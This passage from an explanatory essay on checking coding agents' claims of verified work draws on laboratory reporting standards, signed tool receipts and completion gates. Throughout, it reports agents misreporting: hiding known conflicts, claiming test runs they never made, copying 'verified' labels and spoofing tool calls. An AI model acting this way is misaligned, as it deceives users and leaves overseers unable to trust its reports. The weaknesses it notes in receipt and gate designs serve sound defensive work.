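Deferring to a tool is often reasonable, so the last column isn't necessarily evidence of gullibility. A model that gets nine sums in ten right without help should normally rely on a computer's arithmetic over its own. Similarly, a model should normally rely on a recent search result over its memory. Models aren't told that somebody has tampered with the output. But some of the errors were easy to spot. When the researchers replaced the answer with one to an unrelated question, for instance giving the German chancellor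 as "11" in search results, models repeated it 12.6% of the time.

Failing to tell the user about a known conflict is harder to defend. Across the search and arithmetic tasks, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a wrong value warned the user of a problem. Yet two Qwen models, whose full reasoning was available, mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of the arithmetic runs where they reported the wrong number. In most of those runs, their reasoning also contained the correct number. A user who read only the final report would have seen a computed value with no warning.

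Six of the models repeated the error in 40.2% of cases when the altered arithmetic results came from the tool, compared with 1.8% when the same results came from the user. The source of the number may not explain the whole difference, because the two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool available.

Yang and colleagues told the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. The rate of repeated errors fell from 40.2% to 30.4% in arithmetic and from 75.4% to 70.0% in search, with little loss of accuracy when the tools worked. The gain in search was probably small because a second query to the same corrupted source is not an independent check.

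### "Verified" passed from one agent to another

When several agents work on a project, one may read that a figure is verified and repeat the claim. In *Verification Hallucination in Multi-Agent Systems*, the research project Failure-First describes its own error. A shared statistics file listed 17,311 graded test results when the database contained 10,944, and 220 ungraded results when there were 6,342.

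Successive agents had updated the file's "Last verified" date without querying the database. At least once, an agent compared the file with a second document and found that they matched, but the second document's number had come from the file. The error was found when a person queried the database. Failure-First couldn't establish which session first entered the number, so nobody knows whether it came from a bad query or was made up. This is one case, reported by the people it happened to, and it doesn't show how often errors get repeated and confirmed this way.

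By the odds formula, independent checks by three agents, each with the example's values, would multiply the odds by 2.45 × 2.45 × 2.45, or about 14.7, and raise the owner's belief from 70% to 97%. If the second and third agents only copied the first, the owner's belief would rise only to 85%. A reader who sees three confirmations can't tell these cases apart without knowing what each agent looked at.

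Passing a claim along can also make an error in it harder to find. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted false facts at the first stage of a chain of agents and followed them as later agents turned them into calculations, then prose, then approved conclusions. An error had a 24.6% chance of escaping at the first handover and a 48.3% chance at the second. A false figure in a table is easy to look up, but once an agent has turned it into a sentence about strong growth, the figure may no longer be there to check.

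The same can happen within a single task when a main agent relays its subagents' claims, as may have happened in the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues.

Anthropic advises developers to remove instructions that tell Opus 5 to verify its work or to have a subagent verify it. Anthropic says the model already checks itself and the extra steps add cost without improving quality, but its guide gives no figures. Even if the advice is right about quality, it doesn't address whether a user can rely on the model's report that it checked the work.

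### Measuring the miss rate with planted faults

The owner can estimate her tests' miss rate, m, by mutation testing. A developer makes many copies of a working program, puts one deliberate fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. The share of faulty copies that pass is the estimate. Putting the old yen bug back to see whether any test fails, as suggested earlier, is a mutation test with a single fault.

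Suppose the owner plants 20 faults in a working version of the currency function. Twelve are slips, such as rounding down instead of to the nearest unit, and the tests miss two of them. Eight are misunderstandings about currencies, such as the wrong number of subunits, and the tests miss six. Overall, the tests miss 8 of the 20 faults, which is the 40% miss rate used above.

That average is useful only if the planted faults resemble the agent's real ones. If the agent seldom makes slips but often misunderstands currencies, the relevant miss rate is 75%, and a pass raises the owner's belief from 70% to only 75%. Automatic mutation testing tools mostly make small mechanical changes to the code, so a good score from them is little evidence that the check would catch a misunderstanding.

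Twenty faults also leave a wide margin of error. With 8 of the 20 missed, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is about 19% to 64%, so the owner's belief after a pass could be anywhere from 78% to 92%. Even if the tests had caught all 20 faults, a true miss rate of up to 14% would be consistent with that result. The owner should also exclude from the count any change that doesn't affect what the function does, because the tests are right to pass it.

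To find out what their tests were actually testing, Ma and colleagues replaced a library function with one that does nothing and reran the relevant tests. Before the change, a library from one GPT-5.5 run and a library written by Claude Opus 4.7 had both passed all 29 tests for resizing columns. After it, the GPT-5.5 library still passed all 29, which proved that the demonstration page was not using the library. The Claude library failed 12 of them.

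A check can also be tested on work already known to have failed. In *AgentSWE*, an LLM judge read the source code of every agent built from scratch and scored the code's quality. Excluding Qwen3.6, the weakest model, the average score was 44.2 for agents that scored zero on the unseen cases and 45.8 for the rest, so the judge's scores gave almost no indication of whether the code worked.

### Positive controls

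A search needs a different kind of test, one that uses a positive control. This is an item known to be present that the search should find. Before the owner believes that no customer overpaid in yen, she can add an overcharged yen order to a copy of the database and run the same query. If the query doesn't return that order, its earlier empty result isn't evidence that no customer overpaid.

The control has to use the part of the search that might be broken. The agent that failed to find the event had run a control query that worked, but that query didn't include the faulty filter. *"Not found" is not "does not exist"* illustrates a better control with four invented messages. A search for "alpha" in one channel on 3 January correctly returns nothing. The control searches for "beta" with the same channel and date, and must return the one message that matches.

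The essay's author also planted eight faults in copies of the example's programs. The tests had to catch searches that lost results and a checker that wrongly rejected the true zero. Including both kinds of fault guards against a checker that misses few errors only because it rejects nearly everything.

Positive controls would also have exposed several of the tool failures above. In the archive, searching for a word known to occur after the millionth character of a long document would have revealed the limit, whereas a word near the start would have been found despite it. In the arithmetic experiment, the researchers altered every number that the program printed, so an agent could have discovered the fault by using the program to add two and two.

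A successful control shows that the search can find such an item in the place searched, but not that the owner chose the right place. If some of the yen orders are in a second database, the search will miss them even though the control succeeds.

### Testing the claim as a whole

The owner can measure the agent and its tests together by giving the agent functions she knows to be wrong, asking it to verify each one, and counting how often it reports a pass. In the running example, it would report a pass for 58 of every 100, 30 of them without running the tests and 28 because the tests missed the fault. This rate is the denominator of the fraction in the odds formula, and she can obtain it without knowing f or m separately. She can get the numerator by repeating the exercise with functions she knows to be right.

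The result applies to an agent checking work it is given. An agent checking its own edit may skip more checks, or write tests that repeat more of its own mistakes. The owner should therefore treat 58% as a minimum for the agent's own work until she has tested that too.

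## Stating method, reference and uncertainty in the report

When an agent reports "Fixed and verified, all 212 tests pass", the shop's owner gets a count and a verdict. She doesn't learn which version the agent tested, what it left out or how often the tests miss an error. Customers of testing laboratories have a similar problem because they rarely watch the test. Laboratories have detailed rules about what a report must contain.

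### What a laboratory has to report

Most of these rules come from ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), an international standard usually called ISO/IEC 17025. NIST, the US measurement institute, lists the required items in a one-page summary, *ISO\IEC 17025 Crosswalk* (2018). The table pairs the main items with the errors they plausibly prevent.

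| The report must give | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| An unambiguous description of the item, with its condition where necessary | Applying the result to a different item or a later version |
| The method | Assuming a stricter check than the laboratory carried out |
| The dates of the work and of the report | Relying on a result that later changes have made obsolete |
| Results, with units | Receiving a verdict without the reading behind it |
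| The person who authorised the report | Having nobody to answer for a mistake |
| A statement that the results relate only to the items tested | Extending one result to a whole batch |
| Which data came from the customer or an outside provider | Assuming that the laboratory checked figures it merely received |
| The decision rule behind any pass or fail | Not knowing how much risk of error a "pass" allows |
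| Any change to a report already issued | Confusing the corrected report with the original |

Some of these items look redundant but can prevent misreadings. In European Accreditation's *42.1 Question on Reporting*, a laboratory argued that it didn't need to say that the results relate only to the items tested, because it had printed the product's serial number. The answer was that every test report needs the statement, so that no reader takes the result as approval of a whole batch. The owner who reads "all 212 tests pass" and assumes that her invoices are fine is also applying a result to something that the tests may not have covered.

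The rule about outside providers would apply to a main agent that relays its subagents' results. The agent would have to state which checks it ran itself and which its subagents reported running.

Agents need a stricter rule than laboratories about naming the method. European Accreditation was also asked whether a report must include the method's date of issue or revision. The standard doesn't explicitly require this, and practice differs between countries. A laboratory seldom rewrites its method during a test, but a coding agent can edit the tests it is about to run, so its report should also identify the version of the test suite.

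Laboratories also distinguish a measurement from a statement of conformity, which is a claim that the item meets a specification. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, quotes the extra conditions that 17025 sets for these statements. The laboratory has to state which results the verdict covers, which parts of the specification the item meets or fails, and which decision rule it applied. A decision rule specifies beforehand which outcomes count as a pass, given the uncertainty. The laboratory must agree on the rule with the customer unless the specification already contains one.

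### A function that should run in under 100 milliseconds

Suppose an agent speeds up a function, times it ten times and reports, "Verified: runs in under 100 ms." The ten runs average 97 ms, with a standard deviation of 6 ms. Another ten runs would give a slightly different average. The standard uncertainty of the average, u, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs:

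u = 6 / √10 ≈ 1.9 ms

JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the standard guide to uncertainty, known as the GUM, multiplies this by a coverage factor, k, to get the expanded uncertainty, U. With k = 2, the resulting interval has a coverage probability of about 95%:

U = 2 × 1.9 ≈ 3.8 ms

The result is therefore 97 ± 3.8 ms, and the interval from 93.2 to 100.8 ms extends past the limit. Whether this counts as a pass depends on the decision rule. Many rules use a guard band, a safety margin between the specification limit and the highest measured value that passes. ILAC describes several rules, which give different verdicts on the same ten runs.

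| Decision rule | Guard band | Highest average that passes | Verdict on 97 ms | Risk that a pass is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | None | 100 ms | Pass | Up to 50% |
| ISO 14253-1, a standard for workpieces | 0.83U = 3.1 ms | 96.9 ms | Fail | Under 5% |
| Full guard band, two outcomes | U = 3.8 ms | 96.2 ms | Fail | Under 2.5% |
| Full guard band, four outcomes | U = 3.8 ms | 96.2 ms | Conditional pass | Under 2.5% (up to 50% for a conditional pass) |

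The risks in the last column are upper limits for each rule. For an average of 97 ms, the chance that the true average exceeds 100 ms is about 6%, assuming normally distributed errors and no other information about the function. A "fail" under a guarded rule therefore means that ten runs haven't shown with the agreed confidence that the function is fast enough, not that it is probably too slow. The agent could truthfully write "average 97 ± 3.8 ms (k = 2) over ten runs, within the limit but not by the required margin", but not "verified".

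Even 3.8 ms is slightly too small, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For a sample of this size, NIST uses k = 2.26, which raises U to 4.3 ms and lowers the highest passing average to 95.7 ms. NIST's policy is to report k with U so that readers can see which factor was used.

A guard band lowers the risk that a slow function passes and raises the risk that a fast one fails. JCGM (2012) calls these the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, and treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision. If a slow function would only slightly annoy customers, the owner might reasonably choose simple acceptance. If payments fail after 100 ms, the owner should want a guard band. For speeding tickets, the margin protects the motorist, and ILAC mentions a rule that requires 99.9% certainty that the driver exceeded the limit.

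ILAC expects the parties to agree on the rule before anyone measures, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with another. An agent that chose its rule afterwards could pick simple acceptance whenever the result fell just under the limit. The agent also has to fix the number of runs in advance. Twenty runs with the same average and spread would give U = 2.8 ms, even with the stricter coverage factor, and 97 ms would pass. That result is sound if the agent planned twenty runs, but an agent that keeps adding runs until the average passes gets more chances to pass by luck than the rule allows for.

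None of these figures covers an error that affects every run equally. If the agent's machine is faster than the shop's server, all ten times are too short, and repeating the test won't reveal the error. NIST therefore asks for a list of all components of uncertainty, including those that can't be estimated from repeated readings.

The requirement is also ambiguous, because "runs in under 100 ms" could refer to the average or to every run. With an average of 97 ms, a standard deviation of 6 ms and normally distributed times, about 31% of runs would take longer than 100 ms. If the owner meant every run, the function fails, whatever guard band is used for the average.

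### Uncertainty in a pass or fail

A report of 212 passes has no plus-or-minus figure, but it can still state how the result might vary or mislead.

Some tests depend on timing or a network connection and pass only some of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence. After ten consecutive passes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 26%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59 consecutive passes. The report should therefore give the number of runs and include any failures that preceded the final pass. Repetition doesn't help with a test that always gives the same result, because a wrong function that passes once will pass every time.

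Coverage is the part of the requirement that the check exercised. Programmers often measure it as the percentage of lines of code that ran during the tests, but this can be misleading. A test that only requires the price to be a positive whole number runs the yen code without checking that the price is correct. A list of the currencies whose prices the tests compare with known values would be more useful to the owner.

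If anyone has measured the check's miss rate by planting faults, the report should also state that rate and the number and kinds of faults planted. Otherwise, it should list the miss rate as "unknown".

JCGM calls the probability that an item meets its requirement the "conformance probability". The owner's 85% confidence after a real pass, in the earlier calculation, is an example. That figure depended on her starting belief of 70%, which she can judge better than the agent can. The agent should therefore report what is known about the check and let her combine it with her starting belief. Similarly, NIST leaves out of its stated uncertainty any component that depends on how a customer might use the result.

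### The currency report, rewritten

An agent can apply the laboratory rules by filling in a few fields in its report. The example below shows how the shop's agent could fill them in if it had run 212 of the 240 tests on the delivered code. The version numbers and the command are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and version | Currency-conversion function, version 4e1b; no edits after the test run |
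| Requirement | Correct prices in every currency the shop bills in |
| Method | `pytest tests --ignore=tests/invoicing`, run once |
| Reference | The shop's test suite, version 90c2; the agent changed no tests |
| Raw outcome | 212 passed, 0 failed, 28 not run |
| Scope covered | Conversion and rounding, with known prices for dollars and euros |
| Scope not covered | The 28 invoicing tests, because the agent could not reach the service; no test compares a yen or dinar price with a known value |
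| Uncertainty | The tests missed 8 of 20 faults that the owner planted, including 6 of 8 misunderstandings about currencies |
| Who ran the check | The agent requested it; the harness ran it as tool call 31 |
| Decision rule | Set by the owner: all 240 tests pass, and one known price matches in every billing currency |
| Verdict | Not verified |

The report could open with a summary for the owner: "I changed the conversion function, and 212 of 240 tests pass. The invoicing tests did not run, and nothing has checked yen or dinar prices."

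The owner can use these fields together to check the claim against the five conditions for verification. For example, she can see from the exact command if the agent skipped a folder, or if it just printed a message without testing anything.

Filling in the form could also improve the work. If an agent has to write that no test checks a yen price, it can check one itself by converting ten dollars at 150 yen to the dollar and comparing the answer with 1,500 yen. This takes a few seconds and would expose the original bug.

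### Claims that software can check

A program can examine such fields more easily if every agent records them in the same format. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes such a format, named after a Sanskrit term for the means of valid knowledge. The format extends two existing protocols that agents use to exchange messages with other agents and with tools.

An agent using Pramāṇa labels each important claim as a measurement, an inference, an analogy or a citation. A measurement claim contains the measured value, its unit, the method, the address of the source record and the uncertainty, as well as who made the claim and when. A verification function then fetches the source and compares it with the claim. It returns one of three outcomes:

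- **Verified:** the source supports the claim as recorded.
- **Rejected:** the source doesn't match the claim.
- **Unverifiable:** the function could not settle the question, for instance because it reached no result before a deadline.

The third outcome is useful because a system with only two would have to count a missing source as a success or a failure. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) describes a commercial harness with a similar state for actions. If a request times out after the harness sends it, the action stays "uncertain" until the harness reads the affected system again.

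In Pramāṇa, a "verified" measurement claim is one whose number matches the agent's log. If the agent claims 97 ms, with an uncertainty of 3.8 ms, and its log also contains 97 ms, the function returns "verified" without timing anything or comparing the result with the 100 ms limit. That comparison would need a separate inference claim that names the decision rule, which a program could then apply again. Displaying "verified" without saying what the function compared would recreate the problem that the format is meant to solve.

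An analogy claim can get the label even more easily. If the agent doesn't record a similarity score, the function returns "verified" whenever it can compute one, whatever its value. Kadaboina recommends that regulated users reject such results. For an inference, the function may have to query a language model. An auditor can then see the model's input and output, but repeating the check may produce a different answer.

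Kadaboina supports the design with a formal model and an exploratory pilot. An automatic checker explored 38,563 states of the model and found no violation of rules such as "each claim is issued at most once". The model was small, with two claims and an audit trail of at most six entries, and it covered the order of events, not whether an agent's entries were true.

The pilot used 100 programming problems to test the method Pramāṇa is meant to replace, in which language models review another model's output. A majority vote of three Claude models flagged 98% of programs with planted bugs, but it also flagged 27% of the reference solutions. This apparent false-alarm rate was 5% on one set of problems and 42% on the other, partly because some reference solutions in the second set had real defects that their tests missed. The difference is a reason not to trust a reviewer's error rate from a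 single dataset. The pilot isn't evidence that Pramāṇa works, and nobody has yet reported a field trial of it.

### Claims about what an agent always does

Some verification claims cover many runs, such as a vendor's promise that its coding agent "always tests its changes". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts the preconditions of a professional audit to such claims. A claim is auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the decision rule.

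Zhao's worksheet also has space for the result, the gaps in the records and any questions that no record could settle. In the worked example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". The worksheet narrows this claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Version 3 of the firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment before each email is sent. The evidence comes from the agent's log, the mail gateway's delivery log and a permission server's approval log.

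For one email, the only confirmation was in the agent's own chat interface. The permission log was complete for that period and held no matching approval, so this case alone contradicts the claim. We cannot determine whether another email was approved, because the firm had lost the relevant hour of the log. Even complete records could not show whether the person who approved an email understood it.

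Contradicting such a claim is much easier than supporting it. One proven exception is enough to contradict it, whereas support requires evidence that the records captured every email and that each one complied. The worksheet for "the agent always tests its changes" could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | The full test suite runs on the delivered version, after the last edit |
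| Actions and period | Every fix that the agent reported in September |
| Records and writers | Final reports, written by the agent; log of test runs, written by the test server |
| Decision rule | One report without a matching run contradicts the claim, if the server's log is complete |
| Out of reach | Whether the tests would have caught the errors that matter |

Zhao invented the records in the email example and has not tested the method. A trial would have to show that auditors using the worksheet reach correct verdicts, including "undecidable" where that is correct, and measure how long each check takes.

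### Ways to require such reports

Asking the agent is the easiest way to get a better report, but the evidence for relying on instructions is discouraging. OverclaimBench instructed agents to state how they had scoped their reviews, yet most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. The benchmark did not test agents without this instruction, so the instruction may have helped somewhat.

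Developers can also publish specifications of how their models should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, and train the models accordingly. A requirement in such a document would benefit users who would never think to write the instruction, and critics could cite it as a public standard. But the developer still has to make the model follow it, and retraining has so far reduced false reports without eliminating them.

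A schema is a fixed format that software enforces. The shop's harness could block the word "verified" unless every field has an entry. It could also confirm that the version matches the delivered code, that the tool call exists and that the test counts add up to 240. The agent couldn't leave a gap unmentioned, because it would have to fill in the field for what it didn't cover. Some agents that would have omitted a gap might instead explicitly deny it, and nobody appears to have measured how many. The schema must also accept "unknown" and "not run" as complete answers. If it accepts only numbers, an agent that has none has to make one up to complete it.

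A buyer can write consequences for a false claim into the contract. Zhao advises buyers to ask vendors for claims that follow the worksheet's form and name the writer of each record, and to ask whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain those records. A buyer can also define "verified" in the contract by setting the decision rule, much as a laboratory and its customer do. A company that negotiates its terms for an agent service can do this, but a small shop usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms.

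Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act says that high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", but it doesn't require an agent's final report to agree with the log. As Zhao points out, it also doesn't say which records would settle a given claim. After an amendment in July 2026, the logging duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Kadaboina wrote before the amendment and gives 2 August 2026 as the date for high-risk systems. An agent that fixes a shop's currency function would probably not count as high-risk.

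A schema is the most practical of these options for the owner, because she can add it to the harness now and it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. She should write the decision rule herself, since an agent that sets its own standard for "verified" can lower it whenever the work falls short.

### Reports that nobody reads

Longer reports can make errors harder to notice. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), an opinion piece by an engineer who helps companies modernise old software, describes an agent that wrote over 2,500 words documenting one of a customer's 150 program modules. The customer's experts scanned the first 10 to 20 lines, found them correct and said it looked good. The piece points out that the parts a reader can check easily are usually also the parts a model gets right.

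NIST prefers too much information about a measurement to too little, but it allows the details to go in a separate document that the report refers to. An agent's report could likewise give the verdict and what the check did not cover in its first two sentences, and put the remaining fields in an attached record. Most of those fields are for software to check, or for a person who has reason to doubt the result. The full form is worth completing only for claims that the user will act on, not for every remark in a progress report.

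Microsoft's piece recommends giving experts separate items to confirm or correct instead of a long document to approve. The shop's owner could receive one converted price for each billing currency and mark each one right or wrong. This would take her a minute, and she would probably notice a ten-dollar item priced at 150,000 yen.

### Entries that are false

An agent that writes "all 212 tests pass" without running them can just as easily make up a command, a version number and a count. These details might make the false claim more convincing.

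Laboratories can falsify forms too, but the form is only part of what makes their reports credible. Accreditation bodies, which undergo peer evaluation themselves, assess the laboratories, and a named person authorises each report. A laboratory that invents readings risks losing its accreditation, whereas no comparable institution oversees an agent that fills in the same fields.

The fields make a false claim easier to test, because the owner can run the stated command on the stated version. In the earlier example, the agent claimed a pass for 864 edits, 300 of them without running the tests. Rerunning the tests for all 864 would produce only about 58 failures (7%), because most of the untested edits are correct and the tests miss some of the faulty ones. Ten randomly chosen reruns would have about a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, and thirty would have about an 88% chance. In the other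 242 cases where the agent ran nothing, the tests would pass as the agent had claimed, so a rerun would not reveal that it had skipped them.

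## Records of checks that the agent cannot write

Rerunning the shop's tests exposes few of the agent's invented test runs, because most of the untested code passes anyway. A complete log of the commands that ran would expose all 300 invented runs in the earlier example. The harness can keep such a log because it carries out every tool call.

### Signed receipts

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes NabaOS, a system whose harness writes a receipt, or signed record, for every tool call. It works as follows:

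1. The model requests a call, for example to run the tests.
2. The harness runs the command and collects the output.
3. The harness fills in a receipt and signs it with a secret key that the model never sees.
4. The model gets the output and the receipt's identifier, and writes its report. It labels each factual claim with the kind of evidence behind it and the receipt it relies on.
5. A program compares the claims with the receipts and shows the user how well the records support them.

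Several fields of the receipt are hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and in practice any change to the data gives a different one. The table shows an invented receipt for the test run that the rewritten report listed as tool call 31.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Call 31 |
| Tool | Command line |
| Input hash | Hash of the command `pytest tests --ignore=tests/invoicing` |
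| Output hash | Hash of everything the command printed |
| Result count | 212 |
| Facts taken from the output | 212 passed, 0 failed |
| Time | 14:05:09 |
| Duration | 41 seconds |
| Signature | A code calculated from the fields and the key |

Basu gives this formula for the signature:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(identifier | tool | input hash | output hash | time, secret key)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that turns a text and a key into a 256-bit code. Here, the text is the five listed fields joined together. To check a receipt, the harness recalculates the code and compares it with the one on the receipt. An agent without the key can write something that looks like a receipt, but it has practically no chance of guessing the right code.

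The formula leaves out the result count and the facts, so changing the count wouldn't invalidate the signature, although Basu says it would. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could change 209 passes to 212, and the signature would still match. The harness could catch the change by keeping the original output and counting again, but signing every field would be simpler.

### A true claim and a false one

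Suppose the agent reports that 212 tests pass, citing call 31, and that the 28 invoicing tests pass too, citing call 32. The program finds receipt 31 and confirms that its signature is valid and its recorded count is also 212, so the records support the first claim. It finds no receipt 32, so it flags the second claim as fabricated.

The agent could instead cite call 31 for both claims. The receipt is genuine, but the command left out the invoicing folder. The program can detect this only by reading the command, which it can't recover from a hash, so the harness also has to store the command.

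An agent might also write that all tests pass without citing anything. NabaOS treats a report without labels as having no supporting evidence. Basu found that Claude models followed the labelling instruction about 92% of the time, GPT-4 88% and open-weight models 85%.

### A test with planted errors

Basu evaluated NabaOS on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Each scenario included a user's request, simulated tool output and a response. There were no errors in 600 of them, and the other 1,200 contained planted errors of six types, with 200 scenarios for each type.

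| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct observation | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Checking a response took less than 15 milliseconds. NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the error-free responses. The best of the other methods, a classifier based on features of the response, wrongly flagged 10% of them and caught 68% of the errors.

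Basu's published figures are not quite consistent. The overall detection rate is given as 91%, which agrees with the average across the four languages, but the six equally large groups in the table average only 87%. None of the six percentages corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 200. The 94.2% detection rate for false tool calls is also puzzling, because Basu planted them by inserting identifiers that had no receipt, and a simple lookup should catch every one. The paper doesn't explain why 5.8% were missed.

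Real errors may also be harder to catch than planted ones. An agent can invent a test run without giving a false identifier for the program to look up. NabaOS also relies partly on the model's own labels to tell inferences from observations, and a dishonest or careless model can mislabel them.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 4%, most flags can be wrong if false claims are rare. If 2% of reports were false, close to the 1.8% that Anthropic found in its internal uses of Mythos 5, then among 1,000 reports NabaOS would flag about 18 of the 20 false ones and 39 of the 980 accurate ones. About two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

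### A test with live agents

Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, tested a similar design that doesn't need labels. A small language model looks for sentences in the agent's report that claim a completed action. For each claim, the program searches for a signed receipt of a successful call of the same kind on the same target, such as a particular file.

Maxwell ran 60 tasks with two open-weight models and made some of the tool calls fail. The program flagged 25 of the 26 unsupported reports, but also 13 of the 34 sound ones (38%). In six of those 13, it didn't recognise the name of a tool, such as "git_commit". The other seven were honest reports that the agent had tried something and failed.

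Maxwell accepts these false alarms because each causes only one retry, whereas a missed fabrication can corrupt later work. But asking an agent to rewrite an honest admission could lead it to drop the admission, so I would show these flags to a person instead of sending them back to the agent.

The difficulty was in interpreting the prose. In a separate test, the software rejected all 200 receipts that Maxwell had altered. A general-purpose model with 12 billion parameters, given the same list of executed calls, did about as well on the 60 tasks, catching all 26 unsupported reports with 12 false alarms. The sample is small, and Maxwell founded the company behind the software, but the result favours the structured report described earlier, because a program doesn't have to infer which sentence refers to which call if the agent has to enter "tool call 31" in a field.

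### Checks of an earlier version

A receipt can be genuine but be for the wrong version of the code, as when the agent deleted the dinar's line after the tests had passed. Basu's receipt would not reveal this by itself, because its input hash covers the command, which is the same before and after the edit.

The harness can solve this by adding a hash of the project's files to the receipt. It calculates the hash when the tests run and again when the agent delivers the work. If the two hashes differ, the agent has not tested the delivered version. The hash has to cover every file that could affect the result, including the tests and the table of currencies. If the table is in a different file from the conversion function, a hash of only the function's file would not change when the dinar was deleted.

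Agents have many opportunities to make this mistake. In the experiments of *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, after a turn in which they edited files, agents ran a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run only 6.2% to 13.6% of the time. The share of work that was eventually checked may be higher, because one test run after the last edit can cover all the earlier edits.

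*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that applies this rule to its own software. Each piece of evidence names an exact version of the code, and a change can proceed only if all the required evidence is for the current version. In one case, somebody revised the code after it had passed its tests and a person had approved it for testing. The system cancelled the approval and rejected the earlier test results, even though the new code was part of the same proposed change. This single case, reported by people who work for the company, shows that the rule can work but not how often outdated evidence gets through.

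The rule also cancels a test result when the agent has only corrected the spelling of a comment. If the test suite takes a minute, the agent should run it again, but if it takes hours, the owner can list in advance the files, such as documentation, that may change without a new test.

### Holding back "done"

A completion gate is a rule in the harness that prevents a task from being marked finished until certain records exist. In the design of *ElephantBroker* (2026), each step of a procedure lists the evidence it requires. If something is missing, the agent gets a message such as "Step 3 requires a deployment receipt, not yet provided". The gate accepts claims with a status as low as "self-supported", so its strength depends on who is allowed to supply the evidence.

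The shop's owner could set a stricter gate that allows the word "verified" only with a signed receipt showing that the command `pytest tests` ran on the delivered version with 240 passes. A looser rule, such as "a test command ran", is one the agent could satisfy by running a single test.

Other gates only ask the agent to recheck its work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* compared eight such gates on seven models. On average, they raised the share of solved tasks by 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and changed it by between −0.5 and +6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. The designs that rejected the agent's attempt to finish cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as the baseline. The experiment did not measure whether the agents' claims were true.

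There is less evidence about gates that require records. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes a gate that specifies who may declare a task complete and what evidence they must attach. The paper has little data, most of it synthetic, and presents it as a demonstration of the design rather than a measure of performance.

A gate also has to treat missing evidence as a failure. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) places the gate outside the agent, for example just before new code goes live. The gate checks who signed the evidence, whether it concerns the code about to ship and whether every cited log matches its hash. According to the paper, GitHub, a widely used platform for software projects, counts a required check as satisfied if its status is "skipped" or "neutral". A gate that skips itself when it finds no evidence would therefore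 let the code through.

### From a claim back to its evidence

A long session can produce hundreds of receipts, and a reviewer has to find the few that are relevant to a particular claim. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that runs alongside the agent to help with this. The tool copies the session's records unchanged, and a second model then groups them and adds labelled links between them. A "checked_by" link connects a change to the test that checked it, and a "supports" link connects evidence to a claim. The reviewer starts from the claim and follows the links back to the original output.

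In one of two example sessions, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. After the first version passed its tests, the agent looked up how the library handles missing points in a network, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. Its final report mentioned one passing run, but the links showed which run had covered which behaviour. For the shop, such links could show that the claim "fixed" is based on tests of dollar and euro prices, and that no check is linked to yen prices.

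The copied records are more trustworthy than the links because the second model can group records wrongly or miss a connection. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They call the graph an aid to auditing rather than a source of truth, and they keep the original records next to it so reviewers can check the links.

### Proofs that a model ran correctly

Cryptographers have worked on a different kind of proof for language models, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. A company can use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular output while keeping the model's weights (its learned parameters) secret. In *NanoZK* (2026), the person checking the proof confirms that the weights match the announced model and that each layer's calculation was correct. This would help a customer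 who suspects that a provider has substituted a cheaper model.

A proof that the model computed its output wouldn't help the shop's owner, who needs to know whether the tests ran. If the model writes "all 212 tests pass" without running any, the proof is still valid, because the model did compute that sentence.

Basu makes this argument and also objects that the proofs take minutes, though that second objection has weakened. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method gives up some cryptographic certainty but takes only 5.8 milliseconds to record a commitment to the computation and 12.4 milliseconds to verify it.

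*Sable* (2026) reports proofs 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM's per parameter and token (a token is a word or part of a word), partly because of faster hardware. At those rates, proving 1,000 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model would take roughly 15 to 24 seconds. Sable doesn't hide the model's weights, so its proofs are not yet zero-knowledge. Proofs can still be very slow without a graphics processor. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 526 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019. Faster proofs would still not show whether the tests ran.

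### Who holds the key

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found small-scale spoofing, including of tool calls, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. The harness must therefore make its records where the agent cannot write to them.

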